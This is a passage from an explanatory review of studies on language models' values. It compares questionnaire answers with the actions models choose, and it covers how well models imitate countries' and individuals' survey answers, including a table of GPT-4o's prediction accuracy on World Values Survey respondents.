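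Some of the mismatches also look reasonable. In one scenario about work in India, a model rejected social power, which the questionnaire defines as "control over others, dominance", but then chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and sets deadlines. A manager can do this without caring about dominance. When 27 people from relevant countries checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% of them correct, so faulty actions could account for a fair number of the mismatches.

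The study had no human comparison group, although psychologists have long known that people often fail to act on their stated values. To find out whether models are less consistent than people, researchers would have to give people the same two tasks. Choosing between two descriptions is also still answering a questionnaire. In a stronger test, researchers would give a model a task, such as managing a budget, and record what it does when two values conflict.

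Other studies have found differences that don't depend on these invented actions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models' questionnaire scores often diverge from the values in their open-ended answers. Questionnaire scores are therefore a poor substitute for observing how a model behaves in the setting where people will use it.

### A model's default answers and its imitations

A model's default answers are those it gives when nobody tells it whom to represent. They matter to the many users who just ask a question. The ability to imitate a particular population matters to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, or to a company that wants its chatbot to suit customers in Egypt. A model could answer like an average American by default and still predict Egyptians' answers well.

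Many of the studies above mix models' default answers with answers influenced by the prompt. ValueCompass tells models which country the person they are helping is in, and most of the prompts Rozen and colleagues used assign the model an identity. Segerer's study comes closest to testing defaults alone.

Khan and colleagues instructed models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would, and compared the distance between models' and people's answers with the distance between the answers of people from different countries. The first distance was 6.14 times the second with a prompt from earlier research, and 1.94 times with a prompt that a program had optimised using real survey answers. With either prompt, a country's answers were closer to those of people from another country than to those of a model told to imitate it.

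But the figure of 6.14 is suspiciously high. If countries typically differ by about .11 on a scale from 0 to 1, it implies a difference of about .7, and random answers would usually differ by less. Something other than poor imitation, such as a reversed answer scale, may have contributed. The ratio of 1.94 is more believable and still supports the conclusion. Tao and colleagues also found that instructing models to represent a culture brought their answers closer to those of some countries, but for others it didn't help or increased the difference.

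Imitating one person is harder than imitating a country's average. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* tests this with people who took part in the World Values Survey. A model receives some of a person's answers and has to predict others. On questions simplified to broad positions, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did as follows for 800 people, with three simpler methods for comparison:

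| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's other answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Giving GPT-4o a person's age, income and country helped it predict their answers about as much as giving it 50 of their opinions. But even with 200 opinions, it did slightly worse than a method that always gives the world's most common answer to each question.

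The opinions did contain useful information, because looking up people with similar answers raised accuracy to 73.7%. Training a small Llama model on survey data raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 73.6%. GPT-4o's weak result therefore came largely from how it used the answers it was given, and doesn't show that people's values are too idiosyncratic to predict.
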